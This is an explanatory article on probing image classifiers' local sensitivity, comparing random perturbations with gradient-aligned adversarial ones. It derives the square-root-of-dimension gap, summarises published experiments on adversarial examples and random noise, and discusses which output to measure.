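# Random and gradient-aligned perturbations as probes of a neural classifier's local sensitivity

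## What the two probes are and what each is for

A neural classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of an image, and returns a score for each of several classes. Its local sensitivity at a given input is how much those scores change when the input changes slightly. One common way to measure this is to add a small random change to the input and record how the scores respond. The other is to use the network's derivatives to find the direction in which a score changes fastest, then add a change of the same size in that direction. The two results usually differ a great deal. An image classifier may keep its answer under random noise heavy enough to spoil the picture, but change it after a directed change too faint to see. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) called inputs altered in this directed way adversarial examples.

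Both measurements are useful because noise from a camera sensor is unrelated to the network's weights, while an attacker with a copy of the network can compute a harmful direction. A small response to random changes therefore suggests that the network tolerates sensor noise, but it is weak evidence that the network would withstand an attack.

### Scores, margins and the size of a change

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three colour values per pixel, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1. That count is the input dimension, d. A classifier with ten classes is a function f that maps these numbers to ten scores, and the largest score gives the predicted label. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) uses the same setup for the general case of d inputs and L scores.

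The network's last step, the softmax, turns a set of scores called logits into probabilities that add up to one. It keeps their order, so the class with the largest logit is the predicted class. Suppose the cat photograph gets a logit of 5.0 for "cat", 3.2 for "dog" and less for everything else. The margin is the logit of the originally predicted class minus the largest other logit, here 1.8. If a change to the image pushes the margin below zero, the prediction changes. The images with a margin of zero form the decision boundary, a surface in the 3,072-dimensional space of images that separates those the network labels "cat" from the rest.

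The gradient of a single output, such as the margin, is the list of its d partial derivatives, one for each input value. It points in the direction in which the output increases fastest, and its length is the rate of increase in that direction. The Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives of all ten logits, with ten rows and 3,072 columns.

A perturbation δ is a list of 3,072 changes, and its size ε depends on the norm, the rule for measuring length. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest change to any one value. If every value in the cat photograph moves up or down by 1/255, one brightness step in an 8-bit image, the perturbation has an ℓ∞ size of about 0.004 and an ℓ2 size of about 0.22. Changing a single value by 0.22 gives the same ℓ2 size but an ℓ∞ size 55 times larger. An ε of 0.1 can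 therefore be interpreted only if the norm is given. An ℓ2 perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by less than half a brightness step, while an ℓ∞ perturbation of that size can change every value by 25 steps.

### The two probes

A random probe is a perturbation whose direction favors no part of the input space, scaled to a chosen ε. Fawzi and colleagues draw the direction uniformly from the unit sphere in d dimensions, independently of the classifier. Repeating the probe many times therefore shows how the output usually changes when the perturbation does not depend on the network.

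A gradient-aligned probe has the same size and a direction that depends entirely on the network. Write F for the chosen output and g for its gradient at the input x. For small δ, F(x + δ) is approximately F(x) + g·δ, where g·δ is the sum of each derivative times the corresponding change. Among all perturbations of ℓ2 size ε, that sum is largest when δ is parallel to the gradient:

δ = ε g / ‖g‖₂, with a predicted change of ε‖g‖₂.

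Under the ℓ∞ norm each input value has its own allowance of ε, whatever the others do, so the best choice is to spend all of it everywhere, in the direction of each derivative's sign:

δ = ε sign(g), with a predicted change of ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the ℓ∞ version as the fast gradient sign method, applied to the network's training loss. One reverses the perturbation's sign to lower an output instead of raising it. If the cat's margin is 1.8 and its gradient has an ℓ2 length of 9, the linear prediction places the decision boundary 1.8/9 = 0.2 away, slightly less than the length of a perturbation that changes every value by one brightness step.

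The gradient-aligned probe measures how the output moves when the perturbation is chosen to work against the classifier. In *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024) use two points to show how this differs from random perturbation. Near point A, 99% of inputs keep the correct label, compared with 1% near point B. A test for whether any damaging perturbation exists gives the same result for both points. They conclude that this existence test suits security, while average-case robustness, the share of nearby inputs that keep their prediction, suits debugging and the study of models and datasets.

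### Typical, steepest and worst-case response

The word "sensitivity" covers at least three quantities, and a good deal of confusion comes from measuring one and reporting another.

The typical response is the root-mean-square output change over random directions. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) derives it from the Jacobian for small perturbations. Adding independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every input value changes the output by approximately the Jacobian times the noise. The expected squared length of this change is σ² times the sum of all the squared entries of the Jacobian, because the cross terms between different inputs average to zero. All input directions are weighted equally. Novak and colleagues call this average-case sensitivity and distinguish it from work on adversarial examples, which concerns highly specific perturbations.

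The steepest first-order response, predicted from the derivative at one point, is the slope along the gradient multiplied by the distance, or ε‖g‖₂ in the ℓ2 case. Adding the gradient-aligned probe to the image and running the network again gives the measured response, which matches the prediction only while the function stays close to linear.

The worst case is the largest output change that any perturbation of size ε or less can cause. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as the maximum of the loss over all allowed perturbations, and treat the fast gradient sign method as a one-step approximation to that maximum. For a linear model, the one step reaches the maximum exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues show this with logistic regression on handwritten 3s and 7s, where the error rate rises from 1.6% to 99% at an ℓ∞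 size of 0.25 and no other perturbation within that limit does more damage. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the input moves, so the best direction at the start may not be the best overall. Mądry and colleagues found damaging perturbations that pointed partly against the starting gradient, and the overall correlation with it weakened as the perturbations grew.

A gradient-aligned probe tests only one perturbation, and a worse one may exist. The measured response is therefore a lower bound on the worst case, as long as the perturbed image stays within the valid range of pixel values. The bound can be very loose under gradient masking, where damaging perturbations exist but the computed gradient is uninformative.

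Exact analysis of small networks shows how much a gradient search can miss. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) translated each network into an optimisation problem that a solver can settle, either by producing a misclassified input within the radius or by proving that there is none. They compared the answers with projected gradient descent, which takes many small gradient steps and pulls the result back whenever it leaves the radius. On one convolutional design for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the search found errors on 4.11% of the test images at an ℓ∞ size of 0.1, and the exact figure was 4.38%. At 0.4 the search found 39.22% and the exact figure was 48.98%, but both of these include the 26.13% of images that the network misclassifies with no perturbation. Of the images misclassified only when perturbed,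 the search missed roughly four in ten at 0.4 and about one in nine at 0.1. The networks in the two cases were also trained to resist perturbations of different sizes, but the larger share missed at 0.4 agrees with the direction Mądry and colleagues saw. A single gradient step is even less likely than the repeated search to find an error.

A worst-case probe can also look for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) requires the perturbed image to stay within the valid pixel range, and notes that attacks sometimes drastically overestimate this minimum distance. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) computed the true minimum for a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden units. Under ℓ∞, a strong iterative attack came within about 12%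 of the true minimum on average, but in many individual cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller because the search had settled in a local minimum. The exact method finished on only 38 of its 90 problems for the ordinarily trained network, so the average excludes the problems it could not solve.

Upper bounds on sensitivity also exist, but they tend to be loose. Szegedy and colleagues bounded how much each layer of a large image network can stretch a perturbation. The bounds for its eight weighted layers multiply to roughly 790,000, which is far too large to distinguish a robust image from a fragile one. They note that a small bound would rule out adversarial examples, but a large one does not imply that such examples exist.

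A worst-case measure also assumes that the perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) includes this assumption in its definition of adversarial sensitivity, the largest output change that a label-preserving perturbation of a given size can cause. In that work's linear setting, the true label is a known function of the input, so the perturbations that preserve it can be identified exactly. No such function is known for photographs, so researchers use a small ε instead, presuming that a change too faint to see does not alter the correct label. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a compromise between the average and the worst case, probabilistic robustness, which requires the correct label under all but a small proportion of perturbations.

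### The 2013 comparison

The contrast between directed and random perturbations goes back to the paper that named adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues worked mainly with MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, and searched for the smallest change that would give an image a chosen wrong label. The search minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's length and the network's loss on the wrong label, kept every pixel between 0 and 1, and adjusted the weight until the label changed. They reported the perturbation's size as the root-mean-square change per pixel, and multiplying this by √784 = 28 gives its ℓ2 length.

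Optimised changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%, both for a linear classifier and for a network with two hidden layers. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times as large, left accuracy at 51%, even though the digits were hardly readable. The 0% was guaranteed because the search continued until each image was misclassified, so the result shows only how small the required change was.

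A table in the same paper compares Gaussian noise with optimised perturbations of the same average size. Three networks, each trained on one half of the MNIST training set, had ordinary test errors of 2.0% to 2.1%. Gaussian noise of 0.06 per pixel raised these to between 2.2% and 2.6%. The optimised perturbations produced 100% error on the network they were made for and between 5.1% and 26.2% on the other two. Most of the damage, then, came from the match between the direction and the particular network. The optimised perturbations were found by a long search, so they were not gradient-aligned probes in the strict sense. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the one-step version a year later.

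Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) later compared the two probes image by image in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They used small colour photographs of the same shape as the cat image and networks that each distinguished two classes. For every image that a gradient-based attack could flip, they drew 2,000 random perturbations up to twice as long as the smallest successful attack. In the median pair of classes, only 0.17% of the vulnerable test images changed label under any of the 2,000. They call such a classifier probabilistically stable and deterministically unstable. Fawzi and colleagues had already estimated that when the decision boundary is nearly flat, a random perturbation typically needs to be about √d times as long as the smallest adversarial one to change the label, which is about 55 times as long for the cat photograph.

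### Which probe for which question

The choice of probe is clear for sensor noise and deliberate attack, but less obvious for rounding. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that 8-bit images discard everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. Yet in their best-known example, a perturbation of about that size changes the label a large network assigns. Real rounding errors do not line up with a gradient, so the random probe gives the better estimate of their usual effect. The gradient-aligned probe shows how bad the effect of an unlucky pattern of errors could be.

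A ranking of models by one probe cannot replace a ranking by the other, so the choice of probe depends on what the comparison is meant to predict. Novak and colleagues found, across thousands of fully connected networks, that lower average-case sensitivity went with better performance on unseen data. *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) reports a similar link between the response to random input changes and test loss, in convolutional networks as well. For directed perturbations, *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) plots sensitivity against perturbation size ε for vision models that researchers also use as models of the brain. Sensitivity rises steeply at very small ε in standard models, while models trained for robustness need larger perturbations before their predictions shift.

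| Practical question | Probe | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Will sensor noise change the prediction? | Random, at the size of the real noise | The share of draws that change the class |
| Does rounding to 8 bits matter? | Random for the usual effect; gradient-aligned, with an ℓ∞ size of half a brightness step, for an unlucky case | Whether the margin stays well above zero |
| Could an attacker change the prediction? | Gradient-aligned, then a repeated gradient search | A changed class proves vulnerability; an unchanged one does not prove safety |
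| Which of two models is more sensitive? | Both, on the same images, in the same norm and at the same sizes | Whether the two probes rank the models alike |

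## Why a random direction and the gradient give different answers

To first order, a perturbation changes an output only through its component along the gradient. A gradient-aligned perturbation lies entirely in that direction, while a random one usually has almost no component there, because in a space with thousands of dimensions nearly every direction is close to perpendicular to any given one. Calculating the size of this gap requires only one fact about the network, the number of inputs.

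### The calculation for one output

Take a single output F, such as the margin of the cat photograph, and let g be its gradient. A small perturbation δ of ℓ2 size ε changes the output by about g·δ. If θ is the angle between δ and g, this becomes

change ≈ ε ‖g‖₂ cos θ.

The gradient-aligned probe has a cosine of 1 with the gradient. A random probe's cosine varies from draw to draw, so the comparison depends on the cosine's typical size.

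Let u be a uniformly random unit vector in d dimensions. Rotating the coordinate axes does not change its distribution, so we can point the first axis along the gradient. The cosine of the angle between u and the gradient is then the first entry of u. This entry averages zero because u and −u are equally likely. The d squared entries sum to one and have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has a standard deviation of 1/√d, so the root-mean-square change in the output is ε‖g‖₂/√d and the sensitivity gap is √d.

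With 3,072 inputs, the gap is about 55. A typical random direction has a cosine of 0.018 with the gradient, so it is about one degree from perpendicular. Many networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, take images of 224 by 224 pixels, which gives 150,528 inputs and a gap of about 388.

Drawing more random directions narrows the gap only slightly. When the input dimension d is large, the cosine between a random direction and the gradient is approximately normally distributed, and at d = 3,072 the largest cosine in a million draws is typically only about 0.09.

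The cat photograph had a margin of 1.8 and a gradient of length 9, so a gradient-aligned probe of size 0.2 should bring the margin to zero. A random probe of the same size typically moves the margin by about 0.03, and it raises the margin as often as it lowers it. A random probe would need a size of about 11 to typically move the margin by 1.8. Over 3,072 values, that is a root-mean-square change of 0.2 per value, or 51 brightness steps, which is clearly visible as heavy noise.

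Sensor noise illustrates the same result. If the noise in each input value has standard deviation σ, the whole perturbation has a length of about σ√d, but its component along the gradient, or along any other fixed direction, has a standard deviation of only σ.

The first-order formula is exact for linear classifiers, and *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves a matching result about distances for them. Random noise that changes the label in a small, fixed share of draws must be longer than the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor proportional to √d. The constant depends on the share. For a 1% share, the theorem's lower bound is about 0.31√d, so with 3,072 input dimensions the noise must be at least about 17 times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation.

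### Robust and fragile models have the same small-size gap

Both responses are proportional to the length of the gradient, so that length cancels from their ratio. For a single output, in the ℓ2 norm and at small ε, the ratio is therefore √d for every network that is differentiable at the image and has a nonzero gradient there.

Suppose a second network gives the cat photograph the same margin of 1.8, but with a gradient of length 0.9. The linear prediction then puts the decision boundary 2.0 away instead of 0.2, so a successful attack needs a perturbation ten times as long. Random noise also moves the margin ten times less, so the gap is still 55. A gap of 55 on small colour images is due to the number of input values and is not evidence that a network is fragile.

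The gradient's length is useful only relative to the margin, because logits have no fixed scale. Multiplying every logit by ten also multiplies the margin and its gradient by ten, but it doesn't change the predictions or the decision boundary.

Larger perturbations are the other source of information. The gradient changes along their path, so the linear prediction fails for one or both probes, and the gap can move away from √d. How soon it moves, and in which direction, depends on the network's curvature.

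### Several outputs at once

The Jacobian J, which has one row per logit, describes how all the logits respond to a small perturbation. Like any matrix, J maps some set of perpendicular input directions to perpendicular output directions, scaling each by a factor called a singular value. With C logits and many more inputs, at most C singular values are above zero, labelled s₁, s₂, ..., s_C in decreasing order. Perturbations along the remaining input directions leave every logit unchanged to first order.

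A random unit direction has a mean squared component of 1/d along each of the C special directions. The mean squared change in the outputs, for a perturbation of size ε, is therefore ε² times (s₁² + ... + s_C²)/d. The square root of the sum of squared singular values is the Frobenius norm of J, and it equals the square root of the sum of all the squared entries, the quantity that Novak and colleagues derived from added noise. The typical sensitivity is thus the Frobenius norm divided by √d. The steepest response per unit of size is s₁, so

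gap = √d × s₁ / √(s₁² + ... + s_C²).

If only one singular value is nonzero, the fraction is 1 and the gap is √d, as it is for a network with one output. If all C singular values are equal, the fraction is 1/√C and the gap falls to √(d/C). For ten classes and 3,072 inputs, the gap lies between 17.5 and 55. For the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes and 150,528 inputs, it lies between about 12 and 388. A ten-class network with 3,072 inputs and singular values of 9, 3 and eight 1s has a gap of about 50, close to the upper end because one direction dominates.

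The gap depends on the network only through how its sensitivity is distributed over directions. Doubling every entry of the Jacobian leaves the gap unchanged. Suppose one network has one singular value of 9 and nine zeros, while another has ten singular values of 9. Both have the same steepest response, but the second has a smaller gap, 17.5 against 55, because random noise moves its outputs more. The smaller gap therefore doesn't mean that the second network resists attack better.

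The direction for s₁ moves the full list of logits as far as possible, but this need not change the prediction. For example, if it raises all ten logits by the same amount, their order stays the same. This direction also generally differs from the gradient of the margin or of any single logit. Dividing the margin's response along its own gradient by the typical movement of the full list of logits therefore mixes two different measurements, and the ratio may fall outside the limits above.

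### Steepest directions in different norms

The steepest perturbation of size ε depends on the norm used to measure size. Under ℓ2 it points along the gradient, so the cosine between them is 1. Under ℓ∞ it follows the signs of the derivatives, and the predicted change is ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute derivatives. Under ℓ1 it changes only the input value with the largest absolute derivative.

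*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) derives all these cases from Hölder's inequality. If the perturbation's ℓp norm is at most ε, the largest first-order change is ε times the gradient's dual norm, which is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. By the same pairing, the ℓp distance to a flat decision boundary is the score divided by the gradient's dual norm.

For ℓ∞, the distance depends on ‖g‖₁, and so on both the length of the gradient and how evenly it is spread over the inputs. The gap also depends on this spread. The closest random counterpart of the sign perturbation moves each input value up or down by ε on an independent coin toss. The variances of the contributions ±εgᵢ therefore add, giving a root-mean-square change of ε‖g‖₂. The sign perturbation gives a change of ε‖g‖₁, so the ℓ∞ gap is ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂, which can be anything from 1 to √d.

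The figures below apply this to the cat photograph. The gradient's ℓ2 length is 9 in every row, so the ℓ2 gap is always 55.

| How the gradient is spread over 3,072 inputs | Sum of absolute derivatives | ℓ∞ distance to the boundary, in brightness steps | ℓ∞ gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal size everywhere | 499 | 0.9 | 55 |
| Sizes follow a bell curve | 398 | 1.2 | 44 |
| Equal over one input in ten, zero elsewhere | 158 | 2.9 | 17.5 |
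| All on one input | 9 | 51 | 1 |

If each change is instead drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, the typical response is smaller by a factor of √3, and every gap in the last column is larger by that factor. An ℓ∞ gap is therefore hard to interpret unless the report includes the distribution used to draw the random perturbations.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) prove the general version for linear classifiers in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*. Up to constants that depend only on the chosen flip rate, the random distance is the worst-case distance multiplied by d^(1/p)‖w‖_q/‖w‖₂, where w is the classifier's weight vector and therefore its gradient. With p = 2, this factor is √d for any weights. With p = ∞, it is the ratio in the table. They give the same extreme example, a classifier that uses only one input, for which the random and worst-case ℓ∞ distances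 are of the same order. When the weights point in a random direction, the ℓ∞ factor approaches about 0.8√d as d grows. The ℓ1 factor grows slightly faster, as √(2d ln d), or about 222 for 3,072 inputs.

In practice, the ℓ∞ gap may not distinguish models much better than the ℓ2 gap does. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, trained convolutional networks of one design on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 colour photographs. They used several training methods, including gradient penalties and training on perturbed images, at many strengths. The average ℓ1 and ℓ2 lengths of the loss gradient differed widely between these networks, but the ratio of the two was almost constant across all the training methods. The ℓ∞ gap, which depends on that ratio, was therefore nearly the same in networks of very different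 vulnerability. Vulnerability closely followed the average gradient length.

### The best perturbation within a random subspace

Fawzi and colleagues analysed a case between a single random direction and a free choice of direction. They considered the smallest perturbation that changes the label within the m-dimensional subspace spanned by m random directions. When m = 1, the search is restricted to a random line, and when m = d, it covers every perturbation.

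As calculated above, the gradient has a mean squared cosine of 1/d with each of m perpendicular random directions, so its projection onto the subspace they span is about √(m/d) times as long as the full gradient. For a flat decision boundary, the distance to the boundary within that subspace is therefore about √(d/m) times the shortest distance, which is the law that Fawzi and colleagues prove for linear classifiers. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) uses the same fact about the projection to set a lower limit on how many inputs an attacker can get misclassified by perturbing them within a random subspace.

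Because of the square root, an attacker restricted to a random 1% of the dimensions can still find a perturbation only ten times as long as the smallest one. For the cat photograph, this means about 31 dimensions and a length of 2.0, whereas a single random direction typically requires a length of 11 or more. Fawzi and colleagues built a subspace from shifted and scaled images of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", with one dimension for every 228 inputs. A combination of these images, too faint to see, changed the label of a photograph. The subspace was not random, so the theorem does not cover this example.

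The law is much more precise for large subspaces than for single directions. For m of 250 or more, the squared ratio of distances stays within about 0.8 to 1.3 times d/m in the plotted setting. For m = 1 and one competing class, the bounds that hold with 90% probability allow the unsquared ratio to be anywhere from about 0.31√d to 33√d. Much of that range reflects real variation, because some random lines run almost parallel to the boundary and reach it only very far away. For half of all random lines, the cosine of the angle with the boundary's normal is smaller than 0.67/√d in absolute value, so the median distance to a flat boundary is about 1.5√d times the shortest distance.

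#### The curvature condition

A random direction has to travel far before it reaches the boundary, so the law holds only if the boundary stays nearly flat over that distance. Suppose the boundary is a distance r away and bends like a sphere of radius R. A random line runs almost parallel to it for a distance of about r√d. Over that distance the boundary bends by about (r√d)²/(2R) = dr²/(2R), which is smaller than r only if R is larger than dr/2. With r = 0.2 and d = 3,072 inputs, R has to exceed about 300. For a subspace of dimension m, R only has to exceed (d/m)r/2.

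Fawzi and colleagues make this exact. At each point of the boundary between two classes, they take the largest ball that touches the point and fits entirely on one side, and keep the smaller of the radii for the two sides. The curvature κ is one divided by the smallest such radius anywhere on that boundary. A flat boundary has κ = 0 and a sphere of radius R has κ = 1/R. The √(d/m) law then holds, with somewhat wider constants, if

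κr ≤ 0.2 m / (ζd),

where ζ is close to 1 for large subspaces and grows quickly for very small ones. The condition applies separately to each pair of classes, so the sharp corners where three regions meet do not violate it. It also leaves out classes whose boundary is far from the image.

At m = d/100, the condition requires a radius of curvature of at least about 500r. For a single random direction in a two-class problem with 3,072 inputs, the published constants require a radius of more than 16 million r to guarantee the law with 80% probability, which no one could verify for a trained network. Fawzi and colleagues consider κ hard to estimate in high dimensions, so they show two-dimensional slices instead, in which the boundaries look nearly flat. The curvature they read from one set of slices satisfies the condition for m = d/1000, but a slice can miss a bend in some other direction. The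 condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the law may well hold where the condition fails, though this has to be tested by experiment.

#### The test on trained networks

Fawzi and colleagues tested the law on the small convolutional network LeNet, using MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, and on the larger networks VGG-F and VGG-19, using ImageNet. For each of 1,000 images, they searched for the smallest label-changing perturbation, first in the full space and then in a random subspace. They divided the second length by the first, then divided that ratio by √(d/m), so a result of 1 means exact agreement with the law. The table gives the average and standard deviation of this result across images.

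| Network and data | m/d = 1/4 | m/d = 1/16 | m/d = 1/100 | Subspace dimension at 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.05 ± 0.34 | about 8 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.10 ± 0.19 | about 31 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.04 ± 0.06 | about 1,500 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.08 | about 1,500 |

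The averages are never more than 10% off. For MNIST, the large scatter at 1/100 is about what chance alone would produce with a flat boundary and eight dimensions. For ImageNet, chance would produce a scatter of only about 0.02. Some of the remaining scatter probably comes from boundaries that are not flat, but competing classes and errors in the search could also contribute.

The smallest subspace in the published table has 1/100 of the input's dimensions, or about 1,500 for an ImageNet network. A single random direction corresponds to a ratio of 1/150,528. A search along one must also go nearly 40 times (√1,500) further to reach the boundary than a search in that subspace, so curvature can affect the result more. Fawzi and colleagues do show that the noise needed to change the label in the single-direction case is plainly visible, but they show this for only one photograph, of a cauliflower,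 which isn't enough to establish whether the law holds on average.

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) chooses the axes of a subspace deliberately, starting with the one that has the closest boundary point and adding others whose boundary points are progressively further away. The distance rises smoothly, mostly over the first few axes. So an image can have several short routes to the boundary, even though a random direction is very unlikely to lie close to any of them.

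### Later tests with fully random noise

Franceschi and colleagues tested the missing case two years later. They also replaced the curvature condition with one better suited to modern networks, many of which are built from ReLU units. These units pass positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, so the networks' decision boundaries consist of flat pieces joined at sharp edges. A ball of any fixed radius cannot touch such an edge from both sides, so the earlier measure of curvature fails. The new condition only requires that, near the image, the boundary lies between two parallel planes whose separation is small compared with the image's distance from the boundary. Under that condition, the results for linear classifiers still hold, with the gradient at the nearest boundary point replacing the weight vector.

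They tested VGG-19 on 200 ImageNet photographs. For each norm from ℓ1 to ℓ∞, they looked for the radius of the smallest ball of noise in which 1.5% of random perturbations changed the label, and compared it with a formula based on √d and the worst-case distance. The formula predicted the radius closely in every norm they tried, although they had fitted its one adjustable constant on a linear classifier of MNIST digits. In ℓ2, it puts the required noise at about half of √d times the worst-case distance, which is nearly 200 times that distance for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The factor is below √d because only 1.5% of the perturbations have to change the label.

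This measurement is much better evidence about single random directions than an extrapolation from 1,500-dimensional subspaces. However, Franceschi and colleagues estimated the denominator, the worst-case distance, with a gradient-based search, and any overestimate makes the measured ratio too small.

In a second test, Franceschi and colleagues added Gaussian noise only to the nearly white parts of each photograph, keeping its total strength the same. Their theory predicts that the noise needed to change 15% of the labels should be between 0.5√d and 2√d times the adversarial distance, as long as the gradient has no special relation to the white areas. Across 30,000 photographs the ratio mostly stayed in that range, but it exceeded the upper limit for images with many white pixels. They suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, which would make the noise and the gradient related.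 The √d factor applies to noise with no preferred direction, and the ratio is larger if the noise is concentrated where the gradient is small and smaller if it is concentrated where the gradient is large.

They also applied the formula to rounding pixel values, treating the rounding errors as independent and uniform. For 8,000 photographs, it predicted reasonably well how many bits were needed to keep the label. Most of the images kept their label when cut to about 3 bits per value, although the damage was visible.

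### Networks with random weights

The √d gap holds for any weights, so it cannot explain why networks have adversarial examples so close to ordinary inputs. Results on networks with random weights address that question, and √d appears in them for a related reason.

Consider a linear score w·x in d dimensions, with random weights w. Because w points in a random direction, the cosine of its angle with a fixed image x is typically about 1/√d, and the score is about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d. The gradient is w, so the distance to the boundary is the score divided by ‖w‖, or about ‖x‖/√d. For a small colour image with a root-mean-square brightness of 0.5, that is a perturbation of length 0.5, or about two brightness steps per value. The score is small because the image is nearly perpendicular to the weights, while a perturbation can point straight along them.

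Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, 2021) prove that the same holds for deep ReLU networks with independent Gaussian weights. With high probability, one step along the gradient changes the sign of the output, and the ratio of the step's length to the input's is at most a constant times 1/√d. The proof bounds how much the gradient can change within a ball around the input. A ReLU unit's slope jumps when its input crosses zero, but between nearby inputs, either few units in a wide layer cross zero or their combined effect is small, so the network stays close to linear. The theorem covers networks of fixed depth whose layers do not differ too much in width, and its constants get worse as depth increases.

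Some limit on depth is necessary. Bartlett and colleagues also show that an extremely deep random network is nearly constant, and its output has the same sign for all inputs of a given length, so no adversarial example exists among them. Their example has at least d³ layers, which for the cat photograph would be about 29 billion, so the result does not apply to networks in use. The example does illustrate the earlier point about the gap, because wherever the gradient of this nearly constant function is not zero, a small gradient-aligned probe still moves the output √d times as far as a typical random one, although neither can change the label.

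Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, show that random networks are vulnerable with no upper limit on width and with many kinds of unit besides ReLU. Earlier theorems covered only networks of less than exponential width. Their proof also requires less than the earlier ones, since it establishes near-linearity only along the gradient and not in every direction around the input. They also find that the entries of the gradient in a random two-layer network behave approximately like independent Gaussian numbers. The gradient is therefore spread widely over the inputs, as in the second row of the table on spread, and the ℓ∞ gap is about 0.8√d.

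Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that if every pixel may change by a fixed small amount, the output can change more for a larger image. Training usually starts from random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs of each unit, which keeps signals at a steady strength from layer to layer. Each derivative of a logit then has a typical size proportional to 1/√d. As the image grows, the ℓ2 length of the logit's gradient stays constant, but the sum of the absolute derivatives, which determines how much such a pixel change can alter the output, grows as √d. Goodfellow and colleagues had expected growth in proportion to d because they did not allow for the smaller weights. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports experiments consistent with the √d scaling. In untrained networks, the median ℓ2 distance to an adversarial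 example hardly depends on the number of inputs, while the ℓ∞ distance shrinks as 1/√d.

None of these theorems covers trained networks, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves the near-linear behaviour. Experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that some of it survives. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds inputs but no information, and trained a network at each size. After training, the sum of absolute derivatives still grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability grew with it. Training on perturbed images reduced the growth and, at high strength, removed it, though accuracy began to fall at about that point. As training went on, gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images. Measuring gradient length on training images can therefore make a network look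 less sensitive than it is on new images.

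## Choosing which output to measure

For small perturbations, the sensitivity gap is √d for any single output with a nonzero gradient. However, the two responses, and how they change as the perturbation grows, depend on the output chosen. Suppose a network with three classes gives an image the logits (12, 2, 0), and a perturbation changes them to (12, 7, 0). The margin between the top two logits falls by half, from 10 to 5, but the probability of the predicted class falls only from about 0.99995 to 0.993, which would look flat on most plots. A second change of the same size would make the top two logits equal and bring the probability down to about one half.

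The table compares the usual candidates on this example. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the true class, here taken to be the first class. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The last two columns repeat the calculation after changes that don't affect any decision. One multiplies every logit of the network by ten, and the other adds 3 to all three logits of the perturbed image.

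| Output | Change | All logits ten times as large | 3 added to each perturbed logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the predicted class | −0.0066 | about −2 × 10⁻²² | −0.0066 |
| Cross-entropy loss | +0.0067 | about +2 × 10⁻²² | +0.0067 |
| Divergence from the original probabilities | 0.0064 | about 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.0064 |
| Logit of the predicted class | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| Length of the change in the logit vector | 5 | 50 | 9.1 |
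| Margin | −5 | −50 | −5 |
| Margin change divided by starting margin | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Predicted label | same | same | same |

Only the last two rows have the same value in every column. Multiplying the logits by ten makes the network look ten times as sensitive if one measures the margin, and almost completely insensitive if one measures the probability. Near the decision boundary, however, it makes the probability more responsive, by a factor of about eight in a two-class network with a margin of 0.1.

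### Probability, loss and divergence

The softmax causes the flat response. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) shows that, to first order, the change in a class's probability equals that probability times the difference between the change in its logit and the probability-weighted average change in all the logits. In the example, the second logit rises by 5 but has a weight of 0.000045, so the rule predicts a fall of 0.0002 in the top probability. The actual fall is about 29 times as large. This error would occur even if the logits were linear in the input, so a probability curve can suggest a short linear range in a network that has a long one.

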